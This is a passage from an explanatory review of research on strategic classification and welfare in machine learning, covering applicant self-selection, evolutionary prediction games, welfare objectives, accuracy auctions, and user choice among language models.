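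The results for unequal budgets call for caution because the paper's proof and its printed algorithm calculate revenue differently. The proof multiplies price by units bought, as in the table above, while the algorithm first divides each user's units by their budget. Both methods choose the same prices in this example, but they can choose different prices when budgets differ. The model also keeps true labels fixed, which amounts to assuming that a preparation course teaches nothing useful.

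### Who applies and who stays

People can also respond to a classifier by not applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies a firm that screens job applicants with a classifier, then gives an accurate but costly test to those who pass. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes the classifier's precision, the share of people passing the screen who are qualified. If the job is worth 1 and taking the test costs $c$, members of a group apply only when the precision for their group is at least $c$.

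The firm wants to classify applicants accurately, so it can gain by discouraging groups that are hard to classify from applying. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the qualified share of every group is below $c$, and the classifier can treat groups differently, only one group applies under the most accurate policy. They simulated this with census data on four racial groups and a test cost of 0.7. Ordinary training gave 85.2% accuracy, with an average of three groups applying. Training that anticipated people's decisions gave 91.1%, with an average of 1.1 groups applying.

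As a remedy, Horowitz and colleagues propose statistical parity, which requires the classifier to pass the same share of every group. They argue that groups would then apply in order of their share of qualified members, and that a policymaker could subsidize the test for a group that would otherwise stay away. But guaranteeing that order also requires the classifier to pass qualified people at the same rate in every group. Under parity alone, a firm could pass 30% of each group while choosing qualified people from one and unqualified people from another.

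In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), Rosenfeld and Ohad Einav studied classification by competing providers. For example, suppose one provider is right about 60% of users, and users choose whichever provider is right about them. A rival with an identical model would get half of those users, or 30% of the total. A rival that was right only about the other 40% would get all of them, despite being less accurate. *Performative Recommendation* (2023), written with Itay Eilat, examines how content creators respond to a recommendation system and how their incentives can make content more diverse.

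### Which groups survive retraining

Even after people have joined a service, its accuracy can affect who stays and whom they invite. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) model this as natural selection among groups of users. Each group's data stay the same, but its share of the population, $p_k$, grows if its predictions are more accurate than average. A simple version of this rule is

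$$p_k' = p_k \cdot \frac{\text{acc}_k}{\sum_j p_j\, \text{acc}_j}$$

Suppose a fixed model is 90% accurate on group A and 80% accurate on group B, and the groups start out equal in size. Average accuracy is 85%. After one step, A's share is $0.5 \times 0.90/0.85$, or about 52.9%, and B's is about 47.1%. Average accuracy has risen to 85.3%, although the model's accuracy on each group is unchanged. After 19 steps, A makes up more than 90% of users.

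Retraining may not help B, because the developer fits the model to the current population, which contains more and more of A. For any fixed classifier, overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies weighted by their shares of the population, so plotting it against A's share gives a straight line. A developer with unlimited data and computing power picks the classifier whose line is highest at the current shares. The developer's accuracy therefore follows the highest of these lines at each point, which makes it a convex curve, one that bends upward like a bowl.

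For example, suppose one classifier is 100% accurate on group A and 80% on group B, and another has these figures reversed. If A makes up 60% of users, the first is 92% accurate overall and the second 88%. The developer chooses the first, A gets better predictions, and its share grows. If B had started with 60%, B would have grown instead. An even split can persist, but the slightest change in shares tips the population toward one group.

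Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if each group has a different best classifier and certain continuity conditions hold, only one group remains at any stable equilibrium. Overall accuracy never falls on the way to equilibrium, so tracking it would not warn a platform that it was losing a group. A fairness audit at equilibrium might also find nothing wrong, because all remaining groups receive equally accurate predictions.

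Training is imperfect in practice, which can let groups of users coexist. For example, the ordinary hinge loss is a proxy for the error rate and can bias a classifier against the less common label. Saig and Rosenfeld construct two groups in which the label that is rare in one is common in the other, so the biases cancel when the groups are equal in size. If one group grows slightly, it loses more accuracy from the other's decline than it gains from its own growth, so the shares return to an even split.

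Memorizing errors in the training data can have a similar effect. Saig and Rosenfeld divided the MNIST handwritten digits between two groups, one with mostly even digits and the other with mostly odd ones. In each group, they mislabeled a fifth of the digits of the more common type. A neural network memorized most of these errors, but each group also supplied correctly labeled examples of the digits that were mislabeled in the other. The simulation had a stable mixture of the two groups at which the network's accuracy was 80.4%. Even perfect digit recognition would have scored only 84% there because of the wrong labels.

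Coexistence can benefit both groups without being stable. In a test with CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, one group had the original images and the other had mirror images. Accuracy was 92.6% when only one group remained and 93.5% when the groups were evenly mixed, because each group's images helped the network learn to classify the other's. But whichever group was larger received slightly better predictions, so the even mixture was unstable.

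Saig and Rosenfeld's remedy is to train as if the imbalance were reversed. If the target shares are $p^*$ and the current shares are $p$, the developer trains for shares of $2p^* - p$. With a target of 50% and a current share of 60% for group A, the developer weights A's examples as if A made up only 40%. Group B then gets better predictions and grows back toward half. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, this kept both groups in the population. The method requires knowing $p^*$ and accepting a model that may be less accurate for the current users.

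Saig and Rosenfeld don't think coexistence is always desirable. A recommendation platform may want a varied audience, while people may benefit from settling on a single video format. In the final abstract of *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, they say only that coexistence "becomes possible" under realistic constraints, and their examples don't show how often it happens. The theory also assumes that each group's data never change. It describes where the population ends up in the long run, but not how long that takes, which depends on how strongly users respond to accuracy. The theory doesn't specify the strength of that response.

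### Explicit structure and the general distribution map

Performative prediction can describe all of these changes with its map $D(\theta)$. Horowitz and Rosenfeld, for instance, build their map by first moving each user's features and then updating the label. The framework's guarantee for repeated retraining requires a limit on how much the data shift when the model changes, but it doesn't depend on why they shift, so it can cover causes that nobody has identified.

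That limit need not hold in a market. In one of Sommer and colleagues' simulations, accuracy jumped from about 50% to 95% when the threshold passed a certain point. This tiny change in the classifier meant that a different user's budget set the price, which changed what a large part of the population could afford.

Modeling the mechanism also helps a developer interpret changes after deployment. If a lender's accuracy rises, borrowers may have improved their finances, or a group that received inaccurate predictions may have left. These call for different responses, but the rise in accuracy alone doesn't show which one occurred. An explicit model can also simplify the mathematics. With two groups, Saig and Rosenfeld need to track only one group's share of the population instead of a whole distribution, so they can work out which outcomes are stable even when today's population depends on earlier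 models.

These conclusions depend on the assumed mechanism. If sellers compete instead of coordinating, prices may collapse. If people join a service for its price or because their employer requires it, accuracy may have little effect on who stays. Here too, the researchers only simulated users' behavior. The market model implies that the price of preparation courses should change when universities change the weight they give to test scores, which researchers could check against real prices.

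## The case for social welfare over accuracy alone

An accurate classifier may do little good for the people it classifies. In one of the market simulations, the most accurate classifier was in effect a test of wealth. In the model of retraining, overall accuracy never fell, even as groups of users disappeared. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that developers should state whom they want predictions to benefit and train their models to benefit those people.

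Rosenfeld and Haifeng Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, first posted this argument in February 2025 as *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*. In May 2026 they revised the paper and retitled it *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*. They kept the central argument but added formulas for several measures of welfare, a discussion of who should use the approach, and more on language models. The new title sounds less critical of accuracy, though both versions include accuracy in the objective.

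### Accuracy as a special case of welfare

Welfare economics is the study of how a society should divide limited resources. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. Many outcomes usually meet that test, and they differ in who benefits. A social planner, the real or imagined policymaker who decides how much each person's benefit counts, chooses among them with a social welfare function:

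$$\text{welfare}(\pi; w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x)\,u(x,y;\pi)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy that determines who gets what, $u$ is a user's benefit under that policy, and $w$ is the weight the planner gives that user. The expectation averages over the population.

Suppose every user gains 1 from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one, and every weight is 1. Average welfare is then the share of correct predictions, which is accuracy. Maximizing accuracy therefore also maximizes welfare if everyone gains equally from a correct prediction.

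The planner's choice of how much weight to give each person's benefit can reverse the ranking of two policies. For example, policy A gives a rich person a benefit of 10 and a poor person a benefit of 2, while policy B gives them 6 and 5. Policy A ranks higher if both people count equally, by 12 to 11, but policy B ranks higher if the poor person's benefit counts twice, by 16 to 14.

| Measure of welfare | Policy A | Policy B |
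|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average, with the poor person's benefit counted twice | 7 | 8 |
| Geometric mean (Nash welfare) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Benefit of the worst-off person (after the philosopher John Rawls) | 2 | 5 |

Rosenfeld and Xu discuss all of these measures and don't say which is right. They think system designers should avoid imposing their own beliefs and should give policymakers the means to pursue theirs.

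### Who gets the correct predictions

Rosenfeld and Xu's main example is a school with money to help some students pass an exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model on past students to predict who would benefit from the help, then uses it to select new students. But the model may be least accurate for borderline students, for whom the decision is hardest. Some selected students may decline, leaving places empty, while other students may compete for places by making themselves look more suitable. The model also doesn't account for how much passing the exam would be worth to each student, or how the school's choices distribute the benefits among students.

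Places in the program are an obvious limited resource. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that accuracy is one too, because no realistic classifier is right about everyone. By choosing a classifier, a developer also chooses who will get correct predictions. They suggest starting with the users who benefit most, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(x,y;\hat y)\cdot \mathbb{1}\{y = \hat y\}\,\big]$$

where $\hat y = h(x)$ is the prediction and the second factor is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

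This is the simplest of three stages in their framework. In the second, the developer also models the decisions that follow from predictions and the limits on them, such as a fixed number of places. One student's success may then depend on what others do, since a student has to outdo the competition instead of passing a fixed threshold. In the third stage, the developer includes users' own choices, such as whether to apply or accept a place. The objective becomes

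$$\max_h \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(\pi_h(x),\, c_{\pi_h}(x),\, y)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_h(D) \in A$$

where $r$ is the system's reward, $\pi_h(x)$ its decision, $c_{\pi_h}(x)$ the user's choice and $A$ the set of decisions that the available resources allow.

Maximizing this reward promotes welfare only if the interests of whoever runs the system match the planner's. A school's or a charity's may, but a company may care more about revenue or how long people use its product. Rosenfeld and Xu say a planner then has to give the company a reason to consider welfare, and they list monitoring, subsidies, technical standards, licensing, audits, mandatory disclosure and stress tests as possible tools. A planner could also provide users with useful features directly, such as by paying for the preparation courses that wealthier applicants buy. Rosenfeld and Xu don't propose a particular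 law, and Rosenfeld's Technion homepage has no statement on AI regulation or on wider risks from AI.

### What related research leaves out

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning also consider who gets good predictions, and they usually require some kind of equality between groups. Rosenfeld and Xu object that equality doesn't measure benefit. For example, a classifier that is 80% accurate on each of two groups satisfies equal accuracy, while one that is 90% accurate on the first group and 85% on the second doesn't, even though both groups get better predictions. Fairness rules also tend not to account for what people want and do. A university may admit the same share of applicants from every group, but that does little for a group whose members don't apply.

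They also criticize their own field, strategic classification. It models what users want, but mostly treats users' actions as an obstacle to accuracy and rarely accounts for limited resources. This criticism applies to some of Rosenfeld's earlier work. The strategic hinge loss, for instance, penalizes wrong predictions but not the burden on users, although Levanon and Rosenfeld had also proposed ways to reduce social burden.

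Before the position paper, Rosenfeld had helped develop a method for improving welfare in markets where too many people want the same item (Nahum, Noti and colleagues, 2023, *Decongestion by Representation*). A vacation rental site, for example, may not control prices, but it chooses which few features of each home to show first.

Suppose home A has a balcony and a view, home B has a view and a quiet location, and both cost the same small amount. One user values a balcony at 0.5, a view at 0.2 and quiet at 0.1. The other values them at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. If the site shows only balconies and views, both users choose A. One of them, chosen at random, gets it, and the other gets nothing, so the expected total value is 0.55. If the site shows balconies and quiet instead, the first user chooses A, the second chooses B, and the total value is 1.4.

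The site can't observe these values, but someone who chooses a home values it at its price or more. Nahum and colleagues' training objective therefore adds up the prices of the chosen items and subtracts a penalty for each extra user who chooses the same item. They tested it on simulated markets, with preferences estimated from movie ratings. With only 12 features, they could check every possible display, and the learned display came close to the best one. Methods that only predicted what people would choose did worse, because fewer people ended up with an item.

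Reducing crowding may not raise welfare, because a site could spread people over items they don't want. Nahum and colleagues prove that welfare improves under certain conditions, such as when users care little about the hidden features. They also warn that a platform could use the method for its own benefit or systematically steer some groups away from the items they prefer.

### Auctioning correct predictions

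Rental prices partly reveal what users value, but a correct prediction often has no price. Asking people what a correct prediction is worth to them doesn't work if the system gives more weight to those who report higher values. Everyone would report the maximum, all the weights would be equal, and the system would maximize accuracy again.

Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, propose a truthful auction, meaning one in which each bidder does best by stating the true value. Each person $i$ in the training data submits a bid $b_i$, and the system uses the bids as weights in training:

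$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,\ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda R(f)$$

Here $f$ is the score the classifier uses, $\ell$ is the loss on one person, and $\lambda R(f)$ is a regularization term, which keeps the classifier from fitting the training data too closely. The winners are the people the trained classifier labels correctly. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, and everyone else pays nothing.

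The auction depends on a proof that a person who raises their bid can never lose a correct prediction. If everyone else's bids stay fixed, any classifier's total loss, plotted against one person's bid, is a straight line whose slope is proportional to that person's loss. At each bid, the system chooses the classifier with the lowest line. As the bid rises, it can switch only to flatter lines, which belong to classifiers with a lower loss for that person. A 1981 result by the economist Roger Myerson guarantees that, under the auction's payment rule, a truthful bid is best whatever others bid.

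For example, suppose the system can choose between two classifiers, one that is right only about users A and B and one that is right only about user C. A correct prediction is worth 1 each to A and B and 5 to C. The first classifier is more accurate, with two correct predictions out of three, but the second produces a total benefit of 5 instead of 2. If everyone bids truthfully, the system chooses the second. C pays 2, the lowest bid that would still have won (if ties go in C's favor), and has a net benefit of 3.

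| Bids by A, B, C | Correct for | Payments | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5 | C | C pays 2 | C gains 3 |
| 1, 1, 10 | C | C pays 2 | C gains 3 |
| 1, 1, 1.5 | A and B | A and B pay 0.5 each | A and B gain 0.5 each |
| 4.5, 1, 5 | A and B | A pays 4, B pays 0.5 | A loses 3, B gains 0.5 |
| 5, 5, 5 | A and B | Nobody pays | A and B gain 1 each |

C gains nothing by bidding 10, because C's payment depends on the other bids, and loses the correct prediction by bidding 1.5. A can win by bidding 4.5, but then pays 4 for something worth 1. The guarantee of truthfulness applies only to people who bid independently. In the last row, A and B agree to bid 5 each, so they win for free and total welfare falls from 5 to 2.

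Only people in the training data bid or pay, and later users benefit for free. This is a little odd, because the system needs the bidders' correct labels for training and could simply tell them the answer.

### How much the auction costs

Sadi and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers with a common type of regularization, expected total payments stay below a fixed limit however large the training set gets. They assume, among other things, that features and values are bounded and that the features carry some information about the label. People pay only if their own bid changes their prediction, which can happen only close to the decision boundary. When the training set doubles, about twice as many people fall within any narrow strip along the boundary, but the strip in which one person's bid could matter becomes half as wide, so the number of people who might pay stays about the same.

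Payments behave differently with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each person by a weighted vote of the $k$ most similar people in the training data, including that person. If the other votes go against someone by 2 and they bid 3, they win and pay 2. More data doesn't make one vote less important, because $k$ stays the same. If similar people in some region often have different labels, and $k$ is large enough, expected payments grow at least in proportion to the size of the training set.

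In the experiments, Sadi and colleagues used New Jersey census records to predict whether people earned more than \$50,000, and made up the value that each person placed on a correct prediction. When they based these values on working hours, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by as much as 5% and lost relatively little accuracy. When they assigned higher values to people who earned more than \$50,000 than to those who earned less, welfare rose by 23% and accuracy fell by 21%.

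In the second test, training for welfare gave more correct predictions to higher earners and fewer to lower earners. This follows from the values the researchers chose, but it shows that raising total welfare can leave people with less money worse off. In tests with different training-set sizes, at most 20 people paid. Sadi and colleagues weakened the regularization as the training set grew, which loosens the theoretical limit, but the number who paid still leveled off.

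Real bids would also depend on what people can afford. If C could pay only 1.5, the system would choose the classifier that is right about A and B, although C would benefit more than A and B combined. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and say that a few people might pay for everyone else's benefit or that one social group might make most of the payments. They suggest the system could subsidize the payments or collect them in another form, such as less useful predictions. They also note that people in experiments don't always bid truthfully, even when they know truthful bidding is their best strategy, and that charging people would be unethical in some settings.

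### Objections to the welfare approach

Rosenfeld and Xu argue that resources are limited in any social system, so better predictions alone will not eventually solve these problems, though they concede that they "may be proven wrong". One reason to think better predictions might be enough is that language models gained many unexpected abilities from learning to predict the next word. This objection is stronger for accuracy than for other resources, because a perfect classifier would leave no errors to distribute. A school that knew exactly which students would benefit from help would still have too few places.

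Another proposal is to keep learning and economics separate, so that developers train accurate models and policymakers decide how to use them. This can work. Suppose, in a variant of an example from Sadi and colleagues, that a third of users are certainly negative, a third are certainly positive, and each of the rest has a 50% chance of being positive. A correct prediction is worth 3 to a positive user and 1 to a negative one. Accuracy is 83% whichever label the uncertain third receives, but average welfare is 1.83 if they are labeled positive and 1.5 if they are labeled negative. If an ordinary model estimates the probabilities correctly, a policymaker can apply the values afterward and choose the positive label.

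Separating the two works less well if the model can't be right about everyone, as with A, B and C, because training then determines who gets the errors. It also works less well if people change their behavior in response to the policy. Rosenfeld and Xu call this separation reasonable and expect some independent work to be necessary, but they don't think it will be enough. They point to fairness research, which began because researchers saw a need to build social aims into the learning objective.

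The aim of the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach is to ensure that people can achieve what they seek, not to add up the value of what they get. Under this approach, the school might ask whether every student has a real chance to graduate. Other researchers want to use social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into a group decision. Rosenfeld and Xu see both as complementary to their own approach.

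They also list common criticisms of welfare economics, including its subjectivity, its assumption of rational behavior and its need for a central planner. Comparing benefits between people is an especially serious problem for their formula. In the example of the rich and the poor person, measuring the poor person's benefit in units half as large would double that person's numbers and make policy B better on average, although neither person's situation had changed. Nash welfare avoids this problem because changing one person's units doesn't change its ranking of policies. An auction measures everyone's benefit in money, but then a rich person's willingness to pay may count for more than a poor person's need.

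### Markets and language models

The statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan also wants to bring economics into the design of learning systems. *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) compares AI systems to markets and calls for combining computational, statistical and economic thinking. In the abstract posted in July 2025, Jordan called for designs in which social welfare is "a first-class citizen".

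Jordan argues that more data may not be enough, because people have private information and may benefit from hiding it. For example, a supplier may know that a product is poor, while the buyer has to test it to find out. The buyer can offer a choice of contracts that split the testing costs differently, set so that a supplier can't expect to profit from a poor product. Like the accuracy auction, this makes it costly to exploit private information.

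Jordan pays more attention than Rosenfeld and Xu to the people who supply data and creative work. He describes a music market in which brands pay musicians for songs, and learning systems match brands, musicians and listeners with one another. He sits on the board of the company that runs it. He expects such markets to develop mostly from the bottom up, with regulation where it is needed. Rosenfeld and Xu give a larger role to the social planner, because markets can be efficient without distributing benefits well. All three researchers treat aims such as privacy or equality as things to trade off against other benefits, rather than as fixed requirements.

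Rosenfeld and Xu apply their argument to the alignment of language models, which means training them to behave as people want. Researchers often do this by maximizing a reward based on people's judgments of a model's answers. Rosenfeld and Xu object that this research largely overlooks that users choose between models.

Suppose model X gives every user a benefit of 7. Model Y gives half of the users 9 and the other half 3, and model Z does the reverse. X has the highest average, 7 compared with 6 for Y and Z. But if all three are available, half of the users will choose Y, the other half will choose Z, and everyone will get 9. Companies might not end up offering Y and Z, however, and Rosenfeld and Xu think a planner may need to steer competition toward outcomes that are good for users.
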